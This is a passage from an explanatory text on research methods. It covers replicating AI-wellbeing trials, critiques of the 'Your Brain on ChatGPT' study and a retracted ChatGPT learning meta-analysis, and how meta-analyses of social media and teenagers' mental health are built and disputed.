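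The team should write down what will count as success before it collects any data, because the success rate depends heavily on the definition, as the replications of social science papers showed. Suppose the original trial had 100 people per group and found an effect of 0.4, and a repeat with 1,000 per group finds 0.10 (95 percent range 0.01 to 0.19). The repeat succeeds if the team only requires a significant effect in the same direction. It fails if the effect must be consistent with the original size, because the two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce. It also fails if the team had decided that an effect below 0.2 is too small to matter. Each verdict is correct under its own criterion, so a team that chooses the criterion after seeing the results can report whichever verdict it prefers.

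Another criterion is the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn's "small telescopes" test of whether the original study could have detected the effect at all. The repeat counts against the original if its estimate is significantly smaller than an effect that the original would have had only a 33 percent chance of detecting. For a trial the size of Li's, with about 99 people per group, that effect is about 0.22. Simonsohn recommends that the repeat use 2.5 times the original sample, or about 250 people per group here. It would then count against the original if its estimate were below about 0.07. With this test, a team can convincingly show that a small study failed to replicate without proving that the effect is exactly zero.

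Repeating a null result takes just as much planning. The team needs to decide how small an effect would count as none and check that participants noticed the treatment. If Akbulut and colleagues had found no effect on closeness and had not asked participants whether the chatbot seemed to know them, a critic could have said that the personalisation was too weak to notice.

Akbulut and colleagues' trial is close to a conceptual replication of an earlier study by Kirk and colleagues. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied whether a chatbot remembered past conversations, and measured loneliness, anxiety, depression and well-being over four weeks. As Akbulut and colleagues summarise it, memory had no effect on social and emotional health or on how appealing people found the chatbot, but it did make people more likely to see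 the AI as a friend than as a tool. In their own trial, Akbulut and colleagues found that memory had no effect on closeness, which is related to seeing the AI as a friend but not the same thing. The two studies agree that memory does less than many people assume, though they don't agree on every outcome. They differed in length, topic and model, which makes their agreement more persuasive but also makes it harder to explain where they disagree.

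In a multi-laboratory study, many teams run the same protocol at the same time and publish all the results together. Psychologists have used this method to test well-known findings, as in the Many Labs project. It provides large samples, but its main advantage is showing how much an effect varies from place to place. Suppose the true effect of a chatbot differs between settings with a standard deviation of 0.1. One laboratory testing 3,200 people would estimate the average effect across settings with a standard error of about 0.11, nearly all of it due to having studied a single setting. Twenty laboratories testing 160 people each, the same total, would have a standard error of about 0.04.

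For AI research, the laboratories could also use different chatbots. If ten teams used one model and ten used another, comparing their results would show whether the effect depends on the model. The teams would have to assign models randomly to laboratories, or better still to participants within each laboratory, because otherwise an apparent difference between models could be due to differences between the cities where the studies took place.

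### When the model and the control group change

A psychologist can repeat a memory experiment from 1975 with the same word list, but a team repeating the MIT–OpenAI trial can't rely on getting the same ChatGPT, because OpenAI has replaced its models several times since. If the new result differs, the cause could be the model, the participants, people's greater familiarity with AI, or chance.

METR's study of software developers also had trouble with its control group. The 2025 trial, which found that AI slowed developers down, randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. METR then ran a follow-up with newer models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up considerably, but the method has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make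 the work much faster and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25 percent. If the developer leaves out four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 12 hours without AI and 11 with it, and the measured saving is only 8 percent. Randomising the remaining tasks correctly doesn't fix this, because the developer left out the other four before randomisation.

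METR also found that developers had begun to run several AI agents at once, which undermined its measure of time per task. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand and three hours with an agent, but the developer runs three agents side by side. AI would appear to slow the developer down under the old measure, because each task takes 50% longer, even though the developer finishes six hours' worth of manual work in three.

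By the time of the repeat, the models had improved, the developers willing to work without them had become unusual, and the outcome no longer meant the same thing. The repeat therefore failed as a measurement. It doesn't show that the 2025 result was wrong, so the two trials aren't a failed replication in the ordinary sense.

Studies of loneliness face similar problems. Trials that take chatbots away, like the one by Zhao and colleagues, tend to leave out the most attached users. It is also hard to keep a control group free of AI, because AI is built into search engines, phones and office software. Suppose 90 percent of the treatment group and 40 percent of the control group use a chatbot. The groups then differ by only 50 percentage points in use, so the difference in loneliness will be about half the effect of using the chatbot. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a team would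 need 1,600 people per group instead of 400.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the same difficulties in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, for which they interviewed 16 people who run human uplift studies. These studies measure how much access to AI improves people's performance at a task. The most common subject was biology, including whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Half of the trials the interviewees discussed had 110 participants or fewer. A trial with 110 people in two equal groups can reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.54 standard deviations. That may be adequate for studying a skill that AI changes greatly, but most changes in mood are far too small to detect this way.

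Paskov and colleagues sorted the interviewees' problems into nine types and judged only one to be specific to language models. This was the problem of keeping the treatment the same throughout the study when a company may update the model or its safety filters without notice. If an update reaches everyone in the treatment group on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result averages the effects of the old and new versions. If people join the study at different times, some will get mostly the old version and others mostly the new one.

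Several other problems also arose in older trials, but the usual remedies no longer work well. Participants keep getting better at using AI, people in the control group gain access to it, and everyone arrives with expectations about what it will do. The interviews took place in mid-2025 and included only one person who worked for an AI company, so they provide little evidence of how companies handle these problems internally. They were also about performance, and expectations probably distort answers about loneliness more than scores on a skills test.

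### Making results outlast the model

The most direct remedy is to use a model that nobody can change. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that psychologists who use language models in their research prefer open ones and report their methods in a standard way. This advice applies at least as well when the model itself is being studied. A team can store a model with downloadable weights and run it again in ten years. Studies of open models are less realistic, however, because most people use commercial products with their own memory features, voices and instructions. An open model is therefore best used alongside a commercial one, as a fixed point for later comparison.

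When researchers use a commercial model, they should record the model version, the dates, the instructions that came with it and whether it had memory, because the name "ChatGPT" doesn't tell a later team exactly what participants used. They should also keep sample conversations if participants agree to share them. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest versioned snapshots, which are fixed copies of a model that a company agrees not to alter. Without a snapshot, researchers can at least detect changes by sending the model the same prompts every week. To detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent in how often a chatbot sides with the user, they would need about 400 prompts each time, which a computer can send in minutes.

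Using several models in one study also helps researchers avoid mistaking a quirk of one product for an effect of chatbots in general. As with laboratories, if effects vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.1, an estimate of the average effect from a trial of one model has a standard error of at least 0.1, however many people take part. With six models, that minimum falls to about 0.04. Researchers who only want the average don't need a full-sized group for each model, but those who want to rank the models do.

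Staggered access addresses the disappearing control group by randomly choosing who gets a new product first. A university might give half its departments a chatbot tutor in September and the other half in January, and compare the students in December. Nobody has to give up AI they already use, so people have less reason to refuse. The method works only for products that people can't easily get elsewhere, so it would suit a new feature such as long-term memory better than chatbots as a whole. The comparison also ends when the second group gets access, so it can't reveal effects that take years to appear.

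Researchers can also define the treatment by the AI's behaviour rather than its name. Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal workings to produce five levels of relationship-seeking, meaning how much the chatbot behaves as though it wants a bond with the user. They randomly assigned each participant to one level. If a later team can measure where a new chatbot falls on that scale, they can use the old results to predict its effects. The prediction might be wrong, since a more capable model may show relationship-seeking behaviour that the older one couldn't, but the team can test it with a small trial instead of starting again.

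The best way to find out whether a result changed because the model changed is to test the old and new models in the same trial. Suppose a 2025 trial found that a chatbot increased dependence, and a 2027 team randomly assigns people to the same chatbot, its successor or no chatbot. If the old model increases dependence again and the new one doesn't, the change in the model affects dependence. If neither does, the original result was probably a fluke or depended on the people and habits of 2025. The 2027 team can run this test only if someone has kept the old model.

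## Checking and criticising published findings

Critics can look for flaws in a study before anyone spends months repeating it. The table lists five checks, from least to most demanding.

| Check | What it takes | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Read the method against the claim | A few hours | Conclusions about people, outcomes or periods that nobody studied, or a missing control group |
| Rerun the code | A day or so, if the authors share code and data | Numbers that don't match the paper, coding mistakes, unexplained exclusions |
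| Reanalyse the data | Days or weeks | Results that depend on a few participants, one outcome or one choice of statistical test |
| Publish a comment | Weeks of work | Whether the objection stands up once the authors and other experts can answer it |
| Run a rival study | Months, participants and money | Whether the critic's alternative explanation is right |

It makes sense to read the paper first, because a fatal flaw in the design makes the next two checks pointless. But reading rarely reveals that someone typed in the wrong number.

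Two papers from 2025 show how useful the less demanding checks can be. Many readers took one as evidence that ChatGPT harms thinking and the other as evidence that it helps students learn.

### The "cognitive debt" study

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the electrical activity of people's brains through 32 electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) while they wrote short essays. The team recruited 60 adults from universities around Boston and reported on 54. It randomly assigned 18 to write with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no help. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions, with 20 minutes for each. After each essay, an interviewer asked them to quote a sentence from it and say how much of it was their own work.

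Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, nine from the ChatGPT group and nine from the unaided group. They swapped conditions and wrote again on a topic they had already covered.

The team reported that connectivity, a measure of how signals in different parts of the brain influence one another, was weakest in the ChatGPT group. When former ChatGPT users wrote unaided in the fourth session, their connectivity stayed below the peak the unaided group had reached. The researchers called this "cognitive debt", meaning that people save effort now but think less well later, and wrote of a "likely decrease in learning skills".

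A week after the study's release, Chow (2025) covered it for TIME in *ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills*. Kosmyna told him that she had not waited for peer review because she feared a policymaker would introduce "GPT kindergarten", and that "developing brains are at the highest risk", though the study's youngest participant was 18. According to Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’*, the coverage soon led to headlines about ChatGPT making people dumber. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked journalists to avoid words such as "dumb", "harm" and "brain damage" in their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*. Journalists did exaggerate, but the phrase about learning skills was the researchers' own, and their main test of memory was whether people could quote a sentence.

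In the first session, when the question came as a surprise, none of the 18 ChatGPT users gave a correct quotation, compared with 16 of the 18 people who wrote unaided. Once people expected the question, 14 ChatGPT users answered correctly in the second session and 12 in the third, against 16 unaided writers both times. Chance could easily produce those later gaps in groups of 18 (p = 0.66 and p = 0.23 by Fisher's exact test). The psychologist Cindy Nebel's explanation, in Learning and the Brain's *The Neuroscience Trap*, is that it is harder to quote someone else than to quote yourself.

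The fourth session is the most important because it is the only one that could show an effect lasting after people stopped using ChatGPT. According to the paper's results section, one of the nine people now using ChatGPT quoted correctly, compared with seven of the nine now writing unaided. The discussion section instead attributes the poor score to the people who had lost access to ChatGPT, a reversal that Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. If the results section is right, people could quote their essays again as soon as they stopped using ChatGPT, which is evidence against cognitive debt. If the discussion is right, the difficulty persisted. The original team recorded the interviews, so it could probably settle this quickly by checking the recordings.

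The EEG result from the fourth session may also reflect a difference in practice. The unaided group had already written three essays without help, while the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time. Kovanovic and Marrone (2025), in *ChatGPT and “cognitive debt”*, argue that this difference explains the gap. A fairer comparison is with the unaided group's first session, when that group had slightly less connectivity than the former ChatGPT users had in the fourth. Even this comparison is imperfect because the former ChatGPT users were returning to a familiar topic, as the neuroscientist Adam Green notes in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, a report reprinted from Nature. In the same report, Kosmyna says that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, since it can mean deep engagement, inefficient thinking or overload. Weaker connectivity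 is therefore poor evidence of cognitive debt, even if the measurement is sound.

Stanković and colleagues also doubt the statistics. They calculate that the design needed about 159 people for a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The usual target of 80 percent is less demanding but would still require about 100 people, and the study's 54 participants give roughly a 50 percent chance. The number of tests also raises the risk of false positives. Thirty-two electrodes form 992 directed pairs, so if ChatGPT affected none of them, testing each at the 5 percent threshold would still produce about 50 significant connections. Kosmyna and colleagues say that they corrected for multiple comparisons where necessary, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell how strictly or in which tests.

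One of the comment's weaker points is that a figure with oddly labelled groups may raise concerns about selective reporting. In a paper of 206 pages, a labelling mistake seems likelier. The comment's point about satisfaction is stronger. The paper's conclusion describes the unaided writers as more satisfied, but after the first session 15 of them were satisfied with their essays, compared with 17 ChatGPT users and all 18 people who used a search engine.

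Kosmyna and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the comment. In their FAQ, written months before the comment, they refer readers to the paper's list of limitations and say they expect other teams to try different tasks and populations. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on AI use, still cited the study as a preprint in September 2026.

The study still supports a modest finding. People who wrote with ChatGPT felt less ownership of their essays than people who wrote unaided, and most of the ChatGPT users could not quote what they had just written unless they expected to be asked. Brain activity during writing probably differed too, as it would between any two groups doing different tasks. The study does not show whether ChatGPT weakens people's thinking after they stop using it.

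A rival study could test that. One group would write three essays with ChatGPT and then three unaided, while the other would write six unaided. Each essay would be on a new topic, and teachers would mark the essays without knowing which group they came from. If cognitive debt is real, the former ChatGPT users' third unaided essays should be worse than the other group's third essays. If the original result was due to practice, the two sets should be about equally good. With 64 people per group, the study would have 80 percent power to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. Paying participants at the original rate of $100 for three sessions would cost about $25,600.

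### The retracted meta-analysis

In May 2025 Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 51 studies on ChatGPT and student learning. They reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance by g = 0.867, where g is the effect size d with a small correction for small samples. If this estimate is right, the average student with ChatGPT would outperform about 81 percent of students without it. Effects that large are rare in education research and are a reason to check for errors.

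Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, reports that Wang and Fan suggested that governments introduce policies to promote ChatGPT in education. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), other researchers cited Wang and Fan's paper more than 500 times. Kosmyna and colleagues were among them.

*Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* reports many mistakes in the numbers that Wang and Fan took from the original studies for their meta-analysis, along with inconsistent reporting and problems in the analysis. The critics corresponded with Wang and Fan for two weeks without resolving these problems, then urged the editors to consider retraction.

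A few extraction errors can substantially change an average effect across studies. Suppose a study has 30 students per group, average scores of 75 and 72, and a standard deviation of 10. The effect is 3/10 = 0.3. The standard error of each average is 10/√30, or about 1.8. Someone who mistakes that for the standard deviation will record an effect of 1.64. Five such mistakes among 51 studies would raise a simple average by 0.13, which is more than the effect found in many careful chatbot trials.

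Another paper, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, reanalysed the data to allow for studies with disappointing results that may have gone unpublished, and found no evidence of an effect. This doesn't mean that the effect is zero. Such adjustments depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, and a reanalysis that reuses wrongly extracted numbers repeats the errors.

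The most serious objection concerns the original studies. Suppose one class uses ChatGPT, gets extra exercises and receives instant feedback, while the other listens to lectures. If the first class does better, the exercises or the feedback may be the reason. Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues, in *ChatGPT in Education*, argue that confusing the tool with the teaching method in this way can make results uninterpretable. Their example is another meta-analysis, by Deng and colleagues, but the objection applies to any review that pools such comparisons. According to a commentary from the National Education Policy Center, Alyssa Lawson and colleagues examined the designs of the studies behind both reviews and finished that work before the retraction.

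Wang and Fan could have fixed extraction errors by correcting a spreadsheet and rerunning the analysis. But if the original researchers didn't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the teaching that came with it, no statistical correction can. Even a flawless meta-analysis of such studies would give a precise estimate without making clear what caused the effect.

Ben Williamson, an education researcher, called the meta-analysis premature because it appeared only two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Media coverage* (2026). The problem was that few people had yet checked the studies that Wang and Fan were combining. Publishing early isn't a flaw in itself, since 51 well-designed short trials could provide a lot of evidence about short-term learning.

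The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. According to Government Technology, the retraction notice mentioned only "concerns regarding discrepancies in the meta-analysis". Readers therefore can't tell which numbers were wrong or whether the corrected effect would be 0.6 or zero. The retraction removes the evidence for a very large benefit, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT fails to help students.

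### Criticism before the results are known

All these objections came too late for anyone to improve the studies. Researchers can invite criticism earlier in three ways.

Preregistration commits a team publicly to its hypotheses and analyses. Had Kosmyna and colleagues preregistered, they would have had to name in advance the brain connections they expected to differ, and readers could have separated those from other differences that turned up among hundreds of connections. But a team can preregister a bad design. A preregistered fourth session would still have compared practised writers with beginners. *Drowning in junk science*, a post on a statistics blog, makes the general point that research reforms which remove questionable practices don't turn bad science into good science.

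In a Registered Report, reviewers assess the question and method before the researchers collect data, and the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results. Reviewers can therefore ask for a missing control group while the researchers can still add one. The journal's promise also removes most of the incentive to hunt for a significant result.

Registered Reports seem to support their hypotheses less often than ordinary papers do. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. They found support for the first hypothesis in 44 percent of the Registered Reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers. Some of the gap must come from the choice of topic, because many of the Registered Reports were replications, and researchers may choose the format for claims they doubt. Selective reporting probably accounts for much of the rest.

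In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with opposing views agree in advance on a test and on what result would count against each side. They publish the outcome together, sometimes with a neutral referee. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) argues that this addresses a weakness of preregistration, which is that everyone on the team can still want the same answer.

A well-known example is the research on money and happiness. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that happiness rises with income but levels off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. The two then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. They found that happiness does level off, but only among the least happy 20 percent of people.

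Each side had been partly right. Average happiness can keep rising when one-fifth of people stop getting happier, because the other four-fifths outweigh them. Most people had answered Kahneman's earlier questions near the top of the scale, so the questions mostly distinguished degrees of unhappiness, and his data reflected the group whose happiness levels off. Both men had used standard methods whose assumptions affected their results, and neither had made an obvious mistake that a reviewer would have caught.

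A later collaboration brought together researchers who disagreed about whether prompting people to consider the accuracy of news makes right-leaning Americans share less misinformation. They ran the analysis under a wide range of reasonable choices, a method known as multiverse analysis. The prompts' effect varied with party, but how weak it was among Republicans depended on how the researchers defined partisanship, whom they excluded and which prompt they tested. The analysis didn't settle the dispute in either side's favour, but it showed why their results had differed.

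There is little evidence that adversarial collaboration generally works better. The American Scientist article describes the method's promise as "still largely theoretical", although its authors run and advocate such projects. They want someone to check whether the resulting papers are more reliable than others. The successful examples may also be unrepresentative, because people who agree to work with a rival are probably more open to changing their minds.

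Even so, the disputes over loneliness and social media data are good candidates. A team that thinks companion chatbots reduce loneliness and one that thinks they increase it would have to agree on the comparison group, the questionnaire and the length of the trial. Even if neither team changed its mind, readers would get a result that neither team could dismiss by objecting to the design.

### How criticism goes wrong

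People check a result harder when they dislike it. In *The Neuroscience Trap*, the teacher trainer Andrew Watson describes colleagues who pride themselves on scepticism but embraced the cognitive debt study because it confirmed what they already believed. He had seen the same reaction to a 2023 brain study, which people cited as proof that handwritten notes improve learning. That study had a small sample, made participants type in an unnatural way and didn't measure learning. Watson also discloses that he uses an AI assistant to proofread his posts, which might bias him against research that finds harm.

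Checking studies unevenly distorts a literature, even if every criticism is correct. Suppose ten studies find that chatbots harm people and ten find that they help, and half of each set has a serious flaw. If critics examine only the studies that find harm and discredit the five flawed ones, five studies that find harm and ten that find help will remain, so the evidence will seem to favour chatbots by two to one.

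Critics can also raise doubts to delay action, as the tobacco industry did. From the 1950s, American cigarette companies responded to evidence that smoking causes lung cancer by funding research and calling for more of it. A 1969 memo from one of them, Brown & Williamson, stated the aim openly: "Doubt is our product." The companies objected that a statistical link doesn't prove a cause and that mice aren't people. Both statements are true, and a careful scientist might have made either in 1950. But the companies went on making them after studies of smokers, experiments on animals and examinations of lung tissue had all supported the same conclusion.

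An AI company could use the same tactic against evidence of emotional dependence, so its funding of research would deserve scrutiny. Campaigners can also use it against null results. Someone who dismisses a null result from a four-week trial because the trial was too short, and then dismisses one from a year-long trial on the same grounds, is no longer treating the length of the trial as a scientific question.

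Honest critics get little reward. Careers in science depend on new findings, and according to an article in American Scientist, the system discourages people from publishing null results or repeating old studies. A critic of the cognitive debt paper had to read 206 pages and understand EEG statistics to write a short comment, which is unlikely to help anyone's career. Kahneman, who took part in several exchanges of critique and reply, complained that "hardly anyone ever admits an error" in them.

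Corrections also reach fewer people than the original claim. TIME covered the cognitive debt study within a week, but Stanković and colleagues' comment appeared seven months later. Eight months after that, *PAUSE* still listed lingering effects on unaided writing among the study's findings. Hundreds of papers had cited Wang and Fan's paper before it was retracted, and the retraction doesn't change them. Journals could alert researchers who cited a retracted paper, so that they can check whether their own arguments depend on the retracted result.

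### Telling useful criticism from obstruction

Readers can judge a criticism better by what evidence would satisfy the critic than by the critic's motive, because a paid critic can find a real error and a sincere one can be wrong. A useful objection identifies a specific flaw and explains how it could change the conclusion. The critic can describe a feasible study that would settle the matter, and would raise the same objection to a result they liked. Once that study is done, they accept its result or identify a new flaw in it, rather than demanding a higher standard of evidence.

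"People differ, so we need more research" is not a useful criticism, because it applies to every study and no result could answer it. "The sample was small" becomes useful when the critic says how large an effect the study could have missed or exaggerated, and applies the same standard to equally small studies that favour ChatGPT.

Kovanovic and Marrone's objection meets the standard because they named the flaw, explained how practice could produce the result, and said that the former ChatGPT users would need three unaided sessions for a fair comparison. If those users still lagged behind after three sessions, the objection would fail.

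A critic who passes the test can still be wrong about some things, so readers should check criticism as they would any other claim. For example, Kovanovic and Marrone wrote that six people per condition completed the fourth session, but the paper reports nine.

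## Combining many studies: what research on social media shows

When several teams have studied the same question, researchers can combine the results in a meta-analysis, which averages the measured effects and gives more precise studies more weight. Counting how many studies found a significant effect is a poor method because small studies often miss real effects.

### How a meta-analysis works

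Suppose five teams randomly assign people to limit their social media use or carry on as usual, and compare the two groups' moods. The results in the table are invented. A positive effect means the people who cut down felt better than those who didn't.

| Trial | People per group | Effect (d) | Standard error | Weight if all trials share one true effect | Weight in a random-effects model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
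| A | 50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 4% | 10% |
| B | 200 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 15% | 23% |
| C | 200 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 15% | 23% |
| D | 800 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 62% | 35% |
| E | 50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4% | 10% |

If all five trials estimated the same true effect, the best weight for each would be 1 divided by its squared standard error. Trial D would then get 62 percent of the weight, and the average effect would be 0.13.

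But these results differ by more than chance would usually produce. To check this, researchers take each trial's distance from the average, divide it by the trial's standard error, square it and add up the five figures. The total, known as Q, would average 4 for five trials if the true effect never varied. Here it is 8.47. The excess gives an estimate of the between-study variance, written τ²:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

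Here k is the number of trials and w is each trial's weight, which is 1 divided by its squared standard error. The result is 4.47/371, or 0.012. Its square root, 0.11, estimates the standard deviation of the true effect across settings.

A random-effects meta-analysis adds τ² to each trial's own variance before calculating the weights. This gives Trial D less influence, because even a very precise trial measures the effect in only one setting. The pooled effect becomes 0.17, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.31.

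That interval is for the average effect across settings. A school that wants to know what would happen to its own pupils needs the prediction interval, which also allows for variation between settings and here runs from -0.24 to 0.59. Cutting down on social media helps on average in these trials, but it could plausibly make people feel worse in another setting.

Suppose three more teams ran trials with 100 people per group, got null results (effects of 0.00, -0.05 and -0.10), and never published them. With all eight trials included, the pooled effect falls by two-fifths, from 0.17 to 0.10, and its interval (-0.01 to 0.21) includes zero.

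Reviewers can look for signs of missing studies. The two smallest trials in the table have an average effect of 0.35 and the largest has 0.10, as one would expect if small trials get published only when they find an effect. But small trials might also supervise their participants more closely and so have larger true effects, and reviewers can't tell from these numbers which explanation is right. The random-effects model is more exposed to any publication bias because it gives the two small trials 19 percent of the weight instead of 8.

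### Running every defensible analysis

Research on social media and teenagers' mental health is the strongest challenge to the idea that claims become trustworthy when many researchers study them. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, put the number of correlational studies alone in the thousands, yet researchers still disagree about whether social media does much harm.

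One reason is that the same data can give different answers. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski tried to deal with this problem in a 2019 study, which Orben describes in detail in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis. They used three surveys covering 355,358 teenagers: the Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey and Monitoring the Future from the United States, and the Millennium Cohort Study from the United Kingdom, which also includes parents' responses.

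Their method, specification curve analysis, is closely related to multiverse analysis, and both show the results of every defensible analysis. Its inventors first tried it on a paper claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable analyses, which differed in choices such as which storms to include and how to rate a name's femininity. Few gave a significant result, and the full set looked no different from what chance would produce.

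For the British survey, Orben could average any combination of 24 questions that teenagers answered about their well-being, or any combination of 25 that parents answered. She could measure technology use in six ways, and include control variables or leave them out. These choices allowed (2²⁴ + 2²⁵ − 2) × 6 × 2, or about 604 million, analyses, of which she ran 20,004. The two American surveys allowed 372 and 40,966 analyses.

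The median association between technology use and well-being was -0.035 in the Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey, -0.005 in Monitoring the Future and -0.032 in the British study. A value of -0.035 means a teenager whose technology use is one standard deviation above average has well-being 0.035 standard deviations below average. Orben created 500 artificial versions of each dataset in which technology had no association with well-being, and none had a median association as strong as the real one. The association is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it explains at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being.

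For comparison, she ran the same analysis on other features of teenagers' lives. In the British data, wearing glasses was more negatively associated with well-being than technology use was. In one of the American surveys, eating potatoes was almost as negatively associated with well-being as technology use. She concluded that the effects of technology use were probably too small to justify a change in policy.

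These comparisons are memorable but can mislead. In Monitoring the Future, listening to music had a negative association about 30 times as large as that of technology use. That doesn't show that music makes teenagers miserable, since unhappy teenagers may simply listen to more of it. A correlation can overstate or understate the harm an activity does, so ranking activities by their correlations doesn't rank them by their effects.

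### What the analysis averaged, and for whom

Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2020) replied in the same journal with *Underestimating digital media harm*. Members of the team later reran the original code on a narrower question. According to Haidt and Rausch, the team members looked at social media instead of all technology, at girls and boys separately, and at symptoms of depression and anxiety instead of general well-being. The median association was about -0.20 for girls and -0.04 for boys.

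An average can hide such a difference. Suppose social media has an association of -0.20 for girls and -0.04 for boys, and four other uses of technology, such as television, have none. The average for both sexes is -0.12 for social media and -0.024 across all five uses. The figure of -0.024 is close to the medians that Orben reported, but the association for girls on social media is about eight times as large.

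Some outcomes in the British data were also poorly suited to testing concerns about depression. The parents' questionnaire covered whether a child "shares readily with other children" and often lies or cheats. The controls are also debatable because they included closeness to parents and dislike of school. If heavy social media use weakens that closeness or increases that dislike, adjusting for them removes part of the harm researchers are trying to measure. In the British data, the median association was -0.068 without controls and -0.005 with them.

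Orben had reason to include parents' answers as a check on the teenagers' own, because a teenager in a bad mood may exaggerate both their screen time and their unhappiness. When parents rated well-being, the median association was almost exactly zero. Her critics had also made choices that suited their case. Twenge and colleagues' 2017 analysis of social media in Monitoring the Future gave a result more negative than about 88 percent of the alternative analyses Orben ran.

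The critics were right to separate girls from boys and social media from television, because the public was worried about girls on apps such as Instagram. But an association of -0.20 is still only a correlation, and running thousands of versions of a correlational analysis can't show what causes what.

The same disagreement recurs in meta-analyses. Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies in 2022 and found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being. Haidt and Rausch point out that the same paper reports correlations of 0.18 with anxiety and 0.13 with depression. Readers can therefore cite it for opposite conclusions, depending on whether they are asking about well-being in general or about anxiety. Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues pooled 46 studies of young people in *There Is No Evidence That Time Spent on Social Media Is Correlated* and found no sign that heavier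 users had worse mental health.

### The dispute over the experiments

Experiments can test whether social media use causes harm because they assign participants at random. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson published a meta-analysis of 27 experiments on social media use. The average benefit of using it less was 0.088 standard deviations, with an interval from -0.018 to 0.197. He concluded that the effect was no different from zero and that this undermined claims by Haidt and others.

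Haidt and Rausch responded in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, a series of three posts on Haidt's newsletter, After Babel. They objected mainly that Ferguson had combined very different experiments. Someone who gives up social media for a day may feel irritable and miss it, but these feelings may have passed after three weeks. In the third post, they also alleged errors in the effect sizes, sample sizes and choice of studies.

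Their own first reanalysis used simple averages instead of weighting the studies, a weakness that critics pointed out and they acknowledged in the second post. In the invented table, a simple average would give 0.22 instead of 0.17, because a trial with 50 people per group would count as much as one with 800.

One of the critics, Matthew Jané, wrote that he knew nothing about social media research and was interested only in the statistics. His *A Statistical Interrogation of “The Case for Causality, Part 1”* (2024) examined their reanalysis and, to a lesser extent, Ferguson's original. After they replied, he accepted some of their points in *A Response to Jonathan Haidt’s Response* (2024) but thought they still misunderstood meta-analysis.

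Thrul, Devkota and colleagues published the argument about duration in a journal article, *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*. They divided Ferguson's studies by length of break and got opposite results for short and long ones. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) came out a year after Ferguson's paper and pooled a larger set of 32 randomised trials with 5,544 participants.

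| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Average benefit of using social media less |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | All 27 experiments | 0.09 |
| Thrul and colleagues | Ferguson's experiments lasting under a week | -0.18 |
| Thrul and colleagues | Ferguson's experiments lasting longer than a week | 0.16 |
| Burnell and colleagues | Effects on depression | 0.19 |
| Burnell and colleagues | Effects on well-being | 0.22 |
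| Burnell and colleagues | Effects on anxiety | 0.28 |

The split by duration is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than a trial that randomly assigns people to a short or a long break, because the short and long experiments probably also differed in their participants, their outcomes and how strictly people had to abstain. The choice of studies affects Burnell and colleagues' results too. The figures in the table exclude trials they considered problematic, and including those trials lowers the benefit for anxiety from 0.28 to 0.17.

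The estimates are closer than one would expect from the argument over them. Ferguson's interval reaches 0.197, so his data are compatible with a benefit of 0.16 or 0.19. The commentator Mike Males, who sides with the sceptics, compared the rival estimates, noted that none exceeded 0.20, and called them all trivial. Burnell and colleagues said their results gave "only weak support" for restricting social media, while Haidt and Rausch cite the same results as evidence of consistent improvement.

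Haidt and Rausch also show how a small average effect could matter. On a common well-being scale, people average about 51 points with a standard deviation of 7, and researchers have used scores below 41 as a sign of probable depression. If scores follow a normal distribution, 7.7 percent of people score below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, that share would drop to 5.0 percent, a reduction of about a third.

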